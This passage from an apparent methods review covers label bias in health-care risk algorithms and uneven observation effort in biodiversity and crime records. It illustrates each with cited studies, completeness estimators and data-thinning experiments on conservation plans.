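Like cost, a count of chronic conditions misses the needs of people who do not see a clinician. The *Playbook* acknowledges this and includes diagnosis codes used in place of disease in its list of mismatches. In the 2019 data, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, despite having more known conditions. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The finding of bias would still hold, but a model trained on diagnoses would correct only part of the bias. The laboratory results help less than they seem to, because doctors decide whom to test.

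Checking diagnoses requires measurements that do not depend on people seeking care. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used a national American health survey that included a blood test for diabetes. They trained a model to predict from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a participant with diabetes. They then compared its predictions with a label that also counted participants with a positive blood test. The model underestimated risk in every group, and the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic participants, so using a health label had not removed this kind of gap.

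Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured the effect of such gaps in 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project that took blood from volunteers when they joined. The records lacked a diagnosis for 19% of people with blood results in the range for diabetes, 32% of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anemia. They trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, then used each set to select a tenth of the people without a diagnosis for testing. The models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range results, 23% fewer with signs of kidney disease and 29% fewer with anemia-range results.

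Borderline results do not explain the shortfall. Doctors may reasonably leave a borderline result unrecorded, since a single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, but the model trained on diagnoses still found 48% fewer cases when the team counted only more severe anemia.

Missing records were sometimes more common among white and less deprived participants. Among people with anemia-range results, 57% of non-white participants already had a record, compared with 36% of white participants. The figures were 45% for the most deprived fifth and 34% for the least deprived. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and better off than the British population, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, an analyst should measure the direction of the error for each condition before correcting it, because a blanket adjustment in favor of deprived patients could have made the anemia label worse.

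The choice of label changed who would be tested for diabetes. Among non-white participants without a diagnosis, the model trained on blood results selected 74% for testing and found 89% of the cases. The model trained on diagnoses selected 26% and found 32% of the cases. With either model, about 3% of the non-white people selected had a diabetes-range result, so finding the extra cases took many more tests. The blood marker may also run higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, which would account for part of the difference.

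Waiting for later diagnoses does not solve the problem. Jeong and colleagues also trained a model to predict which people would receive a diagnosis within five years. Of the four anemia models they compared, it was the best at predicting later diagnoses and the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anemia, so a hospital that chose a model by checking predictions against future records would have picked the wrong one for detecting existing anemia.

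The best available fix is to measure illness directly in some patients, whether or not they seek care, and use the results to train the model or at least to test it. Research cohorts and screening programs can supply these measurements. In the UK Biobank models, adding the blood results to the recorded diagnoses recovered part of the loss. Estimating illness in patients who were never tested requires further assumptions.

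*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a statistic meant to identify a good label without measuring the goal. It estimates how many examples a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group's data. If the estimates differ for Black and White patients who share a label, the label may mean different things in the two groups. With total cost as the label, the estimates for Black and White patients in the high-risk category differed by 0.47 on the method's logarithmic scale, so one group would need nearly 40% more examples. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

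The method needed only 1,024 patients, so it can flag a suspicious label with little data, but it cannot show that a label is right. A sick person without a diagnosis does not enter the high-risk category, so high-risk patients from different groups may look alike even if one group has many more undiagnosed members. The diabetes survey found such a gap in diagnoses.

### When cost is the only label available

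Developers who have no measure of health can still reduce the harm by changing the inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding information can make a prediction worse when the label is a proxy.

Let Y be a patient's need, Y′ the cost used in its place, X the inputs already in the model and Z another input under consideration. Suppose the prediction changes in a straight line with Z. The theorem says to leave Z out if, among patients with the same X,

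Cov(Y, Z) and Cov(Y′, Z) have opposite signs on average.

Adding Z then improves predictions of cost but increases the average squared error in predicting need. The same holds if Z carries information about cost but none about need.

Past spending shows how this could happen. Two patients might have the same current illnesses, but one had much higher bills last year. Those bills help predict need if they reflect severity that the diagnoses miss. But they might instead reflect easier access to specialists, in which case the patient will probably have high bills again next year without being any sicker than the other, and a model that uses past spending will rank that patient too high.

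The team tested the idea by comparing two models that predicted future cost, using synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their confidential records. One model used all 150 available inputs. The other dropped past costs and demographic variables, leaving 128 inputs that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. Need was again measured by recorded illness, so the test cannot detect patients whose conditions nobody recorded.

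To apply the theorem, developers must know the sign of the relationship between Z and need, which they cannot calculate without data on need. They have to estimate it from a small sample or argue for it from how the records are created. The theorem also does not justify removing inputs in general, because extra information usually helps when the label differs from the goal only by independent random noise.

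Whether medical algorithms should use race is disputed, and developers need to settle the label before they can sensibly decide. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that when a diabetes model had a good label, leaving out race made it less accurate. Asian patients to whom the race-blind model gave a 1.15% risk actually had a rate close to 2%, which is above the threshold of about 1.5% at which screening becomes worthwhile. When the label is cost, including race could instead help a model predict that Black patients will receive less care. Leaving race out did not protect them in the 2019 case, because the other inputs were enough to predict cost accurately.

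### Need, benefit or cost

Cost is sometimes the right thing to predict. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that an insurer may need to forecast spending to set prices or reserves, but the same forecast may be a poor basis for offering extra care. The developer of the care-management program also had a defensible reason for predicting cost, because the program was partly meant to save money.

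Total cost was a questionable label even for saving money. Obermeyer and colleagues report that care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money would therefore do better to look for avoidable costs. In their experiment, the group selected by avoidable costs was 21% Black, compared with 14.1% for the group selected by total cost. Some of the apparent conflict between saving money and treating patients fairly came from using total cost to measure potential savings.

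None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the program. Health systems assume that the sickest people benefit most, but someone with many advanced illnesses may benefit less from a nurse's calls than someone whose diabetes is just getting out of control. Estimating the benefit requires comparing similar patients' outcomes with and without the program, which is harder than predicting who will be ill. The program can also change the records. If it keeps a patient out of the hospital, a later model may classify that patient as never having needed the program. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists such intervention effects among the problems of predictive models in decision support.

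Predicting benefit can also introduce bias. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) discuss a model that ranks people for lung cancer screening by the years of life they stand to gain. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and place of residence, and the model may give them lower scores as a result. Coots, Linn and colleagues recommend judging an algorithm by its effects on people's lives, and they argue that requiring equal selection rates or error rates across groups can harm members of every group.

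That advice suits the care-management case, where the harm became visible only when someone compared the scores with patients' health. But the people responsible still have to decide how to weigh a year of life against a hospital bill, and how much priority to give the worst-off. Once they have decided, they can use a better label to put that decision into practice.

### Cost-based tools in 2025 and 2026

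Cost remains a common prediction target. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) describes continuing efforts to identify high-need patients and notes that about 5% of Americans account for roughly half of health spending. It aims to make cost predictions more accurate and more equitable across groups. Those improvements are useful for budgeting, but equal accuracy on cost did not prevent bias in the 2019 program, which already predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients.

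Predicted spending also affects payments in Medicare Advantage, under which the US government pays private insurers to cover people who are mostly 65 or older. The government uses a risk score to pay insurers more for patients who are likely to cost more. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) puts annual spending on these plans at over $450 billion. Predicting spending makes sense here because the payments are supposed to cover insurers' costs. But if a group has received too little care in the past, payments based on its past spending can leave insurers with too little money to pay for more care.

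The brief proposes two algorithms that aim for fairer spending levels for minority groups instead of reproducing what Medicare spent before. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) reports the researchers' finding that such changes could reduce disparities without disrupting the payment system. These are proposals tested on past data, and higher payments would help patients only if insurers spent the money on their care. Insurance Daily News' *New Managed Care Findings from University of Pennsylvania Discussed* (2025) describes research on how Medicare's spending-based score is also unfair to rural patients.

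It is hard to find out how many hospitals still choose patients by predicted cost. When the 2019 study appeared, eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment for Scientific American's article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The California Health Care Foundation has since found that clinical algorithms that use race are also hard to track, because they remain embedded in the state's health record systems, laboratories and vendor software, and no one keeps a consistent inventory. A hospital can keep an inventory of its own tools by listing every score its staff use, with the goal and the label next to each.

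## Mapping what has been observed and what has not

Once the objective measures the right thing, the next step is to map data coverage and the observation effort behind it. Most such global maps for wild species start with data from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), the largest open collection of species records.

### What GBIF holds

Governments fund GBIF, and anyone can use its records for free. They come from museums and herbaria, scientific surveys, and volunteer platforms such as eBird and iNaturalist. GBIF held about 3.56 billion records in November 2025 (El-Gabbas, 2026, *A Global, Taxon-Stratified, High-Resolution Sampling-Effort Dataset From GBIF*) and has recently grown by about 1.3 million records a day (Dasgupta, Blankespoor and Wheeler, 2026, *Toward better conservation*).

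Nobody plans this collection as a whole, so the number of records from a place depends on what contributors chose to record there and what they chose to share. Some museums have not yet digitized their specimens, and some national databases hold records that GBIF lacks. El-Gabbas found that country borders become visible on coarse maps of GBIF records, because countries differ in how much they share. A blank area may therefore be one that nobody has visited or one whose records have not reached GBIF.

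### The size of the gaps

*Taxonomic bias in biodiversity data and societal preferences* (Troudet, Grandcolas and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 626 million GBIF records from 24 classes of organisms, comparing each class's record count with the count it would have if records were proportional to known species. Birds had over 200 million more records than expected on this basis, and insects had over 200 million fewer. Birds made up 1% of the species in GBIF but 53% of the records. The median bird species had 371 records, and the median insect species had three. The same classes were over- and underrepresented in the 1950s, and the imbalance has grown since.

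El-Gabbas repeated the count on a much larger scale, using 2.84 billion quality-checked records from 1980 to 2025. The table shows seven of the nine groups in the dataset. The last two columns give the share of land with no records when the map is divided into cells of about 1 km or 20 km.

| Group | Species with records | Average records per species | Land without records, 1 km cells | Land without records, 20 km cells |
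|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 11,177 | 195,000 | 97.1% | 68% |
| Mammals | 5,224 | 6,500 | 99.2% | 83% |
| Vascular plants | 269,600 | 1,200 | 97.3% | 69% |
| Amphibians | 6,125 | 1,200 | 99.7% | 88% |
| Insects | 290,768 | 760 | 98.7% | 79% |
| Fungi | 62,494 | 540 | 99.5% | 88% |
| Arachnids | 29,736 | 270 | 99.7% | 88% |
| All nine groups | 730,386 | 3,900 | 95.2% | 60% |

Birds account for 77% of these records. In 2024, people added 152 million records of perching birds, more than two thirds of the number of insect records added since 1980. But plant records cover almost as much land as bird records, even though there are less than a sixth as many. Most of the extra bird records must therefore come from places that already had some.

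The records are also concentrated in a small area. When land is divided into 1 km cells, 95% of the records come from 0.93% of the world's land. With the same records, the share of land counted as having at least one record rises from 5% to 40% when the cells are enlarged from 1 km to 20 km. A claim that a region is "sampled" therefore means little unless it gives the cell size.

*Sampling biases shape our view of the natural world* (Hughes, Orr and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 742 million records of selected animal groups, on land and in the ocean, from GBIF and a marine database. At a resolution of 5 km, less than 7% of the Earth's surface had any records (11% of the land and 5% of the ocean). Ten countries supplied 79% of the GBIF records, and the United States alone supplied 37%.

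Comparing the two analyses gives a rough idea of how much additional records have improved coverage. About 8% of land had a bird record at 5 km in the 2021 analysis, compared with about 13% in the 2026 dataset, which has roughly three times as many bird records. The teams used different filters and grids, which may account for part of the increase. Dasgupta and colleagues expect the steady flow of new sightings to improve maps of sparsely recorded species, and it probably will, but slowly.

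### Why mass observation did not widen coverage

In *Mass production of unvouchered records fails to represent global biodiversity patterns*, Daru and Rodriguez (2023) sorted about 1.9 billion records of land plants, butterflies, amphibians, birds, reptiles and mammals into museum and herbarium specimens and observations, which leave no physical sample. For each map cell and each family of species, they divided the number of species recorded by the number expected from expert range maps and similar sources.

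Observations vastly outnumbered specimens but gave more complete coverage only for birds. The median plant species had specimens from 12 places and observations from only 10. For butterflies the figures were 10 and 8. Daru and Rodriguez suggest that amateurs mostly record near home, in parks and along hiking trails, while professional collectors are more likely to work in remote areas. Observers also favored larger species.

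Although specimens were better in some respects, those of amphibians, reptiles and mammals were more geographically clustered than observations. The range maps are also an imperfect standard, because experts drew them partly from the same records. Where nobody has looked, the expected number of species may be too low, in which case the comparison would understate how many species are missing from the records.

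### Why people look where they do

Access is the most consistent cause of uneven coverage. In the data Hughes and colleagues analyzed, at least 80% of the land records for each animal group came from within 2.5 km of a road. Daru and Rodriguez found denser records at low altitudes, near airports, in secure regions and in landscapes that people had heavily modified. Countries with higher incomes per person also had better coverage, although income explained only about a quarter of the variation between countries.

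Public taste also affects which species get recorded. Troudet and colleagues compared it with scientific interest by counting the web pages that mentioned each species and the research papers on each order of organisms. For most classes, species with more web pages had more GBIF records, but the number of papers usually had no clear relationship with the number of records. Web pages are a crude measure of taste, and people may write more about a species because others often see it. Still, the result suggests that more research on beetles would not, by itself, bring in many more beetle records.

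El-Gabbas links where taxonomists work to colonial-era collecting, which concentrated specimens, expertise and research institutions in Europe and North America. Some groups of organisms need specialists to identify them, which helps explain why records of fungi and mollusks have grown slowly.

Local politics can affect where data is collected, even within one wealthy country. In *Identifying knowledge gaps in biodiversity data and their determinants*, Guery and Alard (2026) studied Nouvelle-Aquitaine, a French region formed in 2015 from three smaller ones. Ease of access explained the gaps better than a site's ecological appeal did, and the researchers also attribute part of the pattern to local funding and regional political decisions. They warn that one of their measures of appeal, a map of priority areas made with Zonation, tends to highlight the most visited sites.

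An analyst can use these causes to predict where records will be missing, but the same causes make it hard to distinguish missing records from real absences. Roads follow valleys and farmland, for example, so a species with many roadside records may prefer farmland or may just be recorded more often where people drive.

### Drawing a coverage map

The analyst first chooses the units, which are combinations of a place, a period and a group of species. Map cells should be small enough to matter for the decision but large enough to contain records. Guery and Alard divided their region into 856 cells of 10 by 10 km and mapped eight groups separately, including bats, birds and dragonflies, using 2.4 million records made since 2010.

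Groups should contain species that the same people find by the same methods. Bat specialists use sound detectors, while records of other mammals come from camera traps, hunting or roadkill. So a map of all mammal records could show heavy survey effort in a forest where nobody has surveyed bats. El-Gabbas recommends the narrowest group that still has enough records, often a family or an order.

Next, the analyst counts observation effort. The number of visits or hours in the field would be best, but GBIF users usually have to make do with the number of records. Guery and Alard converted this number, N, into an ignorance score:

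ignorance = 5 / (N + 5).

A cell without records scores 1, a cell with five records scores 0.5, and a cell with 45 scores 0.1. The constant 5 is a judgment about how many records a cell needs before a missing species is as likely to be absent as overlooked. The team also tried 1 and 10, and the results changed little.

Many analysts don't need to count records themselves, because El-Gabbas has published free maps of the number of records and the number of recorded species, by year and by group. Hughes and colleagues released earlier maps of sampling density. The same maps can serve as inputs to species distribution models. Having both counts helps because a thousand records might all be of the same few garden birds.

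A zero on these maps means that GBIF has no usable record, not that the species are absent. A cell can also have few records because little lives there, as on a barren plateau. The analyst therefore cannot tell from effort alone how much is missing, and has to estimate completeness, the share of a cell's species that someone has recorded.

### Estimating how many species are missing

A common estimate, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the rarest species in the records. If observers keep finding species they have seen only once, they have probably missed many others. If they have seen almost every species several times, they have probably missed few. Let S be the number of species recorded, f₁ the number recorded exactly once and f₂ the number recorded exactly twice. Then

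estimated number of species = S + f₁² / (2f₂).

Suppose observers have recorded 40 species in a cell, 12 of them once and 6 twice. The formula adds 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 unseen species, for a total of 52, so completeness is 40/52, or 77%. In another cell they have recorded 15 species, 10 once and 2 twice. The formula adds 10²/(2 × 2) = 25, for a total of 40, so completeness is 15/40, or 38%. The cells differ by 25 recorded species but only 12 estimated species, so much of the difference in the records came from how thoroughly people had searched.

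The estimate is a lower bound because some species are harder to find than others. Suppose species i appears in the records λᵢ times on average, following a Poisson distribution. The expected numbers of species with zero, one and two records are

F₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), F₁ = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and F₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, F₁² ≤ F₀ × 2F₂, so the number of unseen species, F₀, is at least F₁²/(2F₂). F₀ equals this lower bound only if every species is equally easy to record. But moths that fly at night or beetles that live under bark may have almost no chance of appearing in daytime records. They add to F₀ but hardly affect f₁ or f₂, so the formula leaves them out.

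An estimate can exceed the true value by chance, because the inequality holds on average. Misidentification can also raise it, because a common beetle logged as a rare one can add a species with a single record.

Guery and Alard used a related formula, Chao2, which counts the years in which observers saw a species instead of the number of records. With m years of data, q₁ species seen in one year only and q₂ seen in exactly two, the number of unseen species is

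((m − 1)/m) × q₁(q₁ − 1) / (2(q₂ + 1)).

The added 1 prevents division by zero when no species appears twice. If the counts in the two example cells referred to years, and there were 15 years of data, this version would estimate 49 species for the first cell and 29 for the second. Completeness would be 82% and 52%, instead of 77% and 38%. The choice of formula changes completeness by only 5 percentage points in the well-surveyed cell but by 14 in the other, so small differences between poorly surveyed cells are not very reliable.

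### Cells too poor to judge

The estimate fails in cells with very few records. If a cell has a single record, the Chao2 formula adds no unseen species, so completeness comes out at 100%. If it has nine records of nine different species, the formula gives 43 species. If one of those nine records were instead a second sighting, in a different year, of one of the other eight species, the estimate would fall by more than half, to 18.

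Guery and Alard made no separate estimate for cells with fewer than ten records, reasoning that it would tend to be too high, though the single-record case shows that it can also be too low. They then divided the number of species seen in each cell, including these, by the average estimate for its natural area, such as the mountains or the coast. This makes neighboring cells comparable but assumes that they hold similar numbers of species. A planner who uses this method should mark the cells with the fewest records as unknown on the map, because a score that relies on an average from other cells looks the same as a measured one.

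García-Roselló, González-Dacosta and Lobo (2025), in *Geographic biases undermine environmental representativeness of European biodiversity data*, used accumulation curves instead. An accumulation curve shows how the number of species recorded in a cell grows as records are added. It flattens as new species become harder to find, and the level it approaches estimates the cell's total number of species. They applied this method to 682 million GBIF records from 7,274 European cells, of a size that would be about 55 km across at the equator. They called a cell well surveyed if its completeness, the share of the estimated total already recorded, was at least 90%.

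Birds had 2,908 well-surveyed cells, while insects had 29 because their 93 million records were spread across more than 57,000 species. No cell was well surveyed for all 20 classes. The well-surveyed bird cells represented the climates and terrain of 83% of the cells in the study area, compared with 19% for insects. Europe has the most records of any region and the longest tradition of collecting them, so insect coverage elsewhere is probably worse. Planners should check which group a high completeness score describes.

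### Testing rates and late records in health care

In health data, the units are clinics and groups of patients, and observation effort is how often clinicians examine or test patients. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in each of two groups. It tests 600 people in the first group for diabetes and finds 60 cases, and tests 300 in the second and finds 45. The records show diabetes in 6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second, but 10% of tests in the first group were positive, compared with 15% in the second.

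Neither pair of figures gives the true rates, because doctors tend to test people they already suspect are ill. But a table of testing rates by clinic and group shows where the number of diagnoses is an unreliable measure of how many people are ill. Finding out how many cases are missing requires direct measurements like those from UK Biobank.

Some records are late rather than missing. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025), Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues examined records of 5.3 million adults from American primary care practices. The data provider had dated and kept every update, so the team could reconstruct what an analyst would have known at any earlier time. Information on race or ethnicity arrived late for 73% of patients, and the length of the delay differed between groups.

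The team then looked at 1.8 million patients as they would have appeared just after the first quarter of 2018, when only 59% had a recorded race. An analyst working then would have had to leave out the other 41%. This would have understated testing rates for HbA1c, a blood test used for diabetes, by 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the group, because patients whose race was recorded late were older, less healthy and more frequent visitors.

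The error went in the same direction for every group, so it partly canceled out in comparisons between groups. The average error in the gap between two groups' HbA1c testing rates was 1.3 points. Errors were larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points.

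Guessing patients' race from their names and addresses did not reliably fix these errors. Waiting three years reduced the average error to below 0.1 points, but few hospitals can wait that long. A hospital can instead keep the date of every update, recalculate an old quarter's figures using the data available on several later dates, and use the changes to judge how far to trust its latest figures. This works only for information that eventually arrives. Gosciak and colleagues had to exclude about 900,000 patients whose race never appeared in a usable form.

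### Victimization surveys

Coverage in police records can mean the share of the population served by agencies that submit data or the share of crimes those agencies learn about, and the two are easy to confuse. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police agencies serving 96.2% of the US population contributed to its national crime data. That figure measures only the first kind of coverage.

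To find out, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks people directly. In a normal year, its National Crime Victimization Survey covers about 240,000 people aged 12 or older in 150,000 households. Interviewers ask about crimes in the previous six months and whether anyone told the police. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, give these reporting rates:

| Type of crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
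|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |

If a city had equal numbers of car thefts and other thefts, the police would hear about three times as many car thefts. People who did not report a crime said, for example, that they feared reprisal, believed the police would not help, or felt the crime was too trivial.

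The large changes for robbery and rape warrant caution. These figures come from the old questionnaire, which the Bureau gave to only half the usual sample in 2024 while it tested a new one. The changes are statistically significant, but they are based on few cases because these crimes are rare, so an analyst who needs a reporting rate for robbery should combine several years.

The survey is also an imperfect record of crime. Newsroom America's *Justice Department Releases First Victimization Estimates From Redesigned National Crime Victimization Survey* (2026) reports that the Bureau switched fully to the new questionnaire in January 2025. For 2024, when both versions were in use, the rate from the old one was 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people. Truman and Tapp's *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 28.7 from the new one. For property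 crime, the old and new rates were 97.6 and 138.0 per 1,000 households. The new property crime rate includes vandalism, but even without vandalism it is about 30% higher than the old rate. Different questions can therefore uncover many more crimes in the same country and year.

Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of*, notes that the survey's trends have largely resembled those in police data, so underreporting may distort national crime trends less than it distorts crime levels. But a city choosing where to send patrols needs to know whether reporting differs between neighborhoods, and a national sample contains too few people from any one neighborhood to measure this.

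### Looking for gaps within crime records

When no local survey exists, an analyst can look for areas whose records differ from those of similar areas. In November 2026, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues developed such a method in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* and tried it on about 1.86 million crime records from Mexico City. They divided the city into hexagonal cells and kept the 1,058 that had at least 30 records.

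Each cell has a profile that describes when its crimes occurred, what types they were and how long people took to report them, among other features. A neural network condenses the profile into a short list of numbers, having learned from examples of adjacent and distant cells. The method then finds the 32 cells with the most similar lists, which are often far apart in the city, and averages their profiles, giving more weight to closer matches. If p is the cell's own profile and p̄ the average, the divergence score is

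1 − p · p̄.

A cell scores higher the more its profile differs from those of its peers. The team flagged the top 5%, or 53 cells. Of these, 45 stayed in the top 5% when the team varied the number of peers from 10 to 45.

Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues warn that a cell may be flagged because of its land use, its policing or the kinds of crime that happen there, so a flag does not show underreporting. The method can also miss gaps, because if people in a set of similar areas rarely go to the police, those areas will match one another and none will be flagged. The stable ranking shows that the number of peers matters little, but the team had no independent data on unreported crime to check the flags against.

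Small record counts may also explain some of the flags. The five highest-scoring cells had between 32 and 45 records each, while the average cell had about 1,700. A profile that spreads 33 crimes over 24 hours will look unusual largely by chance. Cells with fewer than 30 records, where reporting may be weakest, received no score. A city could use the flags to decide where to run a local victimization survey first, but the survey should also include some unflagged and unscored cells, since the method cannot rule out underreporting there.

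## Testing whether gaps in the data change the recommendation

A coverage map shows where records are thin, but a gap affects the decision only if filling it would change what the optimizer selects. Nobody can check this directly because the missing records do not exist. An analyst can instead run a degradation test by taking a case with good records, removing some of them in the pattern of the real gaps, and seeing how much the recommendation changes.

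### How to run the test

The analyst first needs a well-covered case that resembles the one in question, such as a thoroughly surveyed province or a hospital with unusually complete records. The test then has five steps:

1. Run the optimizer several times on all the records and measure how much its solutions differ from one another.
2. Thin the records in the way the real ones are thin. If surveyors rarely leave the road, for example, the analyst might keep each record with probability e^(−d/2), where d is its distance from a road in kilometers. This keeps 37% of the records at 2 km and 5% at 6 km.
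3. Go back to the full data and remove the same number of records at random. This is the control.
4. Repeat both kinds of thinning many times, since any single draw may be unusual, and rerun the optimizer with the same settings each time.
5. Compare the plans by what they select, what they miss and what they cost, using the full records as the standard.

The first step matters because many problems have several equally good solutions, so two plans can differ even when the data are identical. The last step needs the full records because a plan made from thinned data will meet all its targets on the thinned data.

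Thinning the data at random, as a control, separates the effect of having few records from the effect of having them in the wrong places. If random thinning does as much damage as patterned thinning, more records of any kind should help. If patterned thinning does much more damage, the planner needs records from the neglected places.

### The protea experiment

Grand, Cummings and colleagues (2007) ran a full version of this test in *Biased data reduce efficiency and effectiveness of conservation reserve networks*, using the protea family of flowering plants in South Africa's Cape Floristic Region. Over ten years, 478 volunteers had made more than 250,000 records of these plants. The team treated the records of 375 species and subspecies as complete, divided the land into planning units, and dropped every unit that nobody had surveyed, which left 9,016.

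The team thinned the data in three ways. The first made records less likely to be kept the farther they were from a minor road, as if surveyors visited remote sites too rarely to find every species. The second removed whole sites in the same way, as if surveyors reached fewer remote sites but recorded everything at those they reached. Each of these methods kept about 30% of the records, and about 90% of those kept were within 2 km of a minor road, compared with 52% in the full data. The third method imitated surveyors who overlook small populations. It kept every record of more than 100 plants and a smaller share of the rest as population size fell, leaving about 60% of all records.

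The team made 1,000 datasets with each method and paired each dataset with a random sample of equal size. It then used Marxan to look for the smallest set of sites that contained every recorded species at least once.

With the full data, Marxan needed 96 sites. With the biased data, it typically needed 9–17% more, or about 105 to 112. These larger networks also protected fewer species, because the biased datasets had lost all trace of some. The median number lost was between 4 and 21, depending on the method, or about 1–5% of the total. The random samples lost only one to three. Few of the lost species got in by luck: on average, sites selected for other plants sheltered no more than two of them. (A later section takes up whether well-known species can stand in for others.)

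Thinning makes networks larger because it hides where species occur together. Suppose a remote site holds three species. A planner with full data can protect all three by buying that site. If surveyors recorded only one of them there, the optimizer has to select other sites for the other two.

Thinning the data also changed which sites were selected. Grand and colleagues measured overlap as the number of sites in both networks divided by the number in either. The median overlap between the thinned and full-data networks ranged from 0.11 to 0.25, which for networks of this size means that only about 20 to 40 of the original 96 sites remained. Equally good solutions from the full data had an overlap of 0.43 with each other, or about 58 shared sites, so the existence of equally good alternatives explains only part of the change.

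A network built on different sites can work nearly as well. The random 60% samples also produced networks in mostly different places, but they detected 99.7% of species and needed only 5% more sites. The team also measured how much larger a network becomes when it is repaired late. They kept the sites already selected and added others until the network held every species. A network that began with a random 60% of the records ended up about 6% larger than one planned with full data. Both kinds of road bias led to a much larger increase than random samples of the same size.

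The matched samples show that bias caused most of the species losses. Even the random samples with about 30% of the records typically lost no more than three species. Road bias most harmed sparse species with small ranges and narrow habitat needs, because all their populations can be far from a road.

### Why thin records can make a site look irreplaceable

If sparse data always led to neglect, thinning should have made sites look less valuable. But it increased the number of sites that the team called irreplaceable, meaning that Marxan selected them in all 1,000 of its runs on a dataset:

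| Data | Records kept | Irreplaceable sites | Correlation with full-data scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 46 | – |
| Random control for abundance bias | About 60% | 52 | 0.57 |
| Abundance bias | About 60% | 57 | 0.47 |
| Random control for road bias, by record | About 30% | 61 | 0.36 |
| Road bias, by record | About 30% | 63 | 0.30 |
| Random control for road bias, by site | About 30% | 57 | 0.40 |
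| Road bias, by site | About 30% | 60 | 0.31 |

The last column compares how often Marxan selected each site with thinned and with full data.

The likely reason is that thinning the records makes species look rarer than they are. Suppose a shrub grows at five sites. With full data, the optimizer can protect it by selecting any of the five, so none is irreplaceable for that shrub. If only one record survives, the optimizer must select that site every time. It then overvalues that site and undervalues the other four, and if the site is beside a road, the plan will favor the roadside.

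The result for irreplaceable sites differs from the result for lost species. Thinning by road, record by record, added 17 irreplaceable sites, but random thinning of the same size added 15. Most of the false irreplaceability therefore came from having few records rather than from the bias. A planner with sparse data should be skeptical of a site whose high priority depends on the only record of a species, even if surveyors chose their routes at random.

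The exact figures depend on the setup. The team required only one occurrence of each species, used a quick search method that may miss the smallest network, and entered the raw records rather than maps from a species distribution model. Such a model can fill some gaps, but it can also spread an error over a wide area.

### Even and uneven thinning of the blackbird records

The blackbird experiment described earlier did use such models. Before thinning one side of an imaginary border, Cobos and colleagues cut the records of all 21 species evenly across the United States, first to a random 10% and then to 1%.

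At 10%, the priority area along the Gulf Coast and in Florida disappeared, and southern New England gained priority. At 1%, the priority areas became zigzag north-south bands. But maps of how many species live in each place looked much the same at all three levels, apart from a northward shift at 1%. The differences grew as the data passed from the models to Zonation. A planner who compared only the species maps would have concluded that thinning the data did little harm, so the comparison has to include the final recommendation.

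The Gulf Coast and Florida lost their priority after both the one-sided cut and the even cut to 10%, so their loss is weak evidence that the imbalance itself caused it. The shift in Texas's priorities toward the better-recorded side is stronger evidence. A random cut of the same total size as each one-sided cut would have separated the effect of imbalance from the effect of having less data more clearly.

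Thinning the records to 1% left two oriole species with one record each. The team excluded both from every comparison so that all the plans would cover the same species. This makes the maps comparable but leaves out the species that thinning hurt most. To measure the full harm, a planner should count such species as missed, as in the protea experiment.

Adding existing reserves and heavily used land obscured these shifts, so it is safest to run the test both with and without such layers. If the plan is stable only with them included, the stability may come from those layers, which are the same in every run, and is weak evidence about the species data.

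### When costs matter more than species

A single map of land costs can affect a plan more than thousands of species maps. Kujala, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2018), in *Not all data are equal*, explain this with a simple scoring rule that divides a site's benefits by its costs:

site value = B / C,

where B adds up n species maps and C adds up m cost maps. If the values in one species map rise by a fraction x, the site's value rises by about x/n. If the values in one cost map rise by x, the site's value falls by about x/(m + x).

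A review covered 39 studies that combined biodiversity data with costs, threats or habitat condition. The studies used an average of 741 maps of species and other natural features, and those that divided benefits by costs used an average of 1.9 cost maps. At these averages, a 10% change in one species map alters a site's value by about 0.01%, while a 10% change in one cost map alters it by 5%. If there is only one cost map, doubling a site's cost halves its value, however many species the plan covers.

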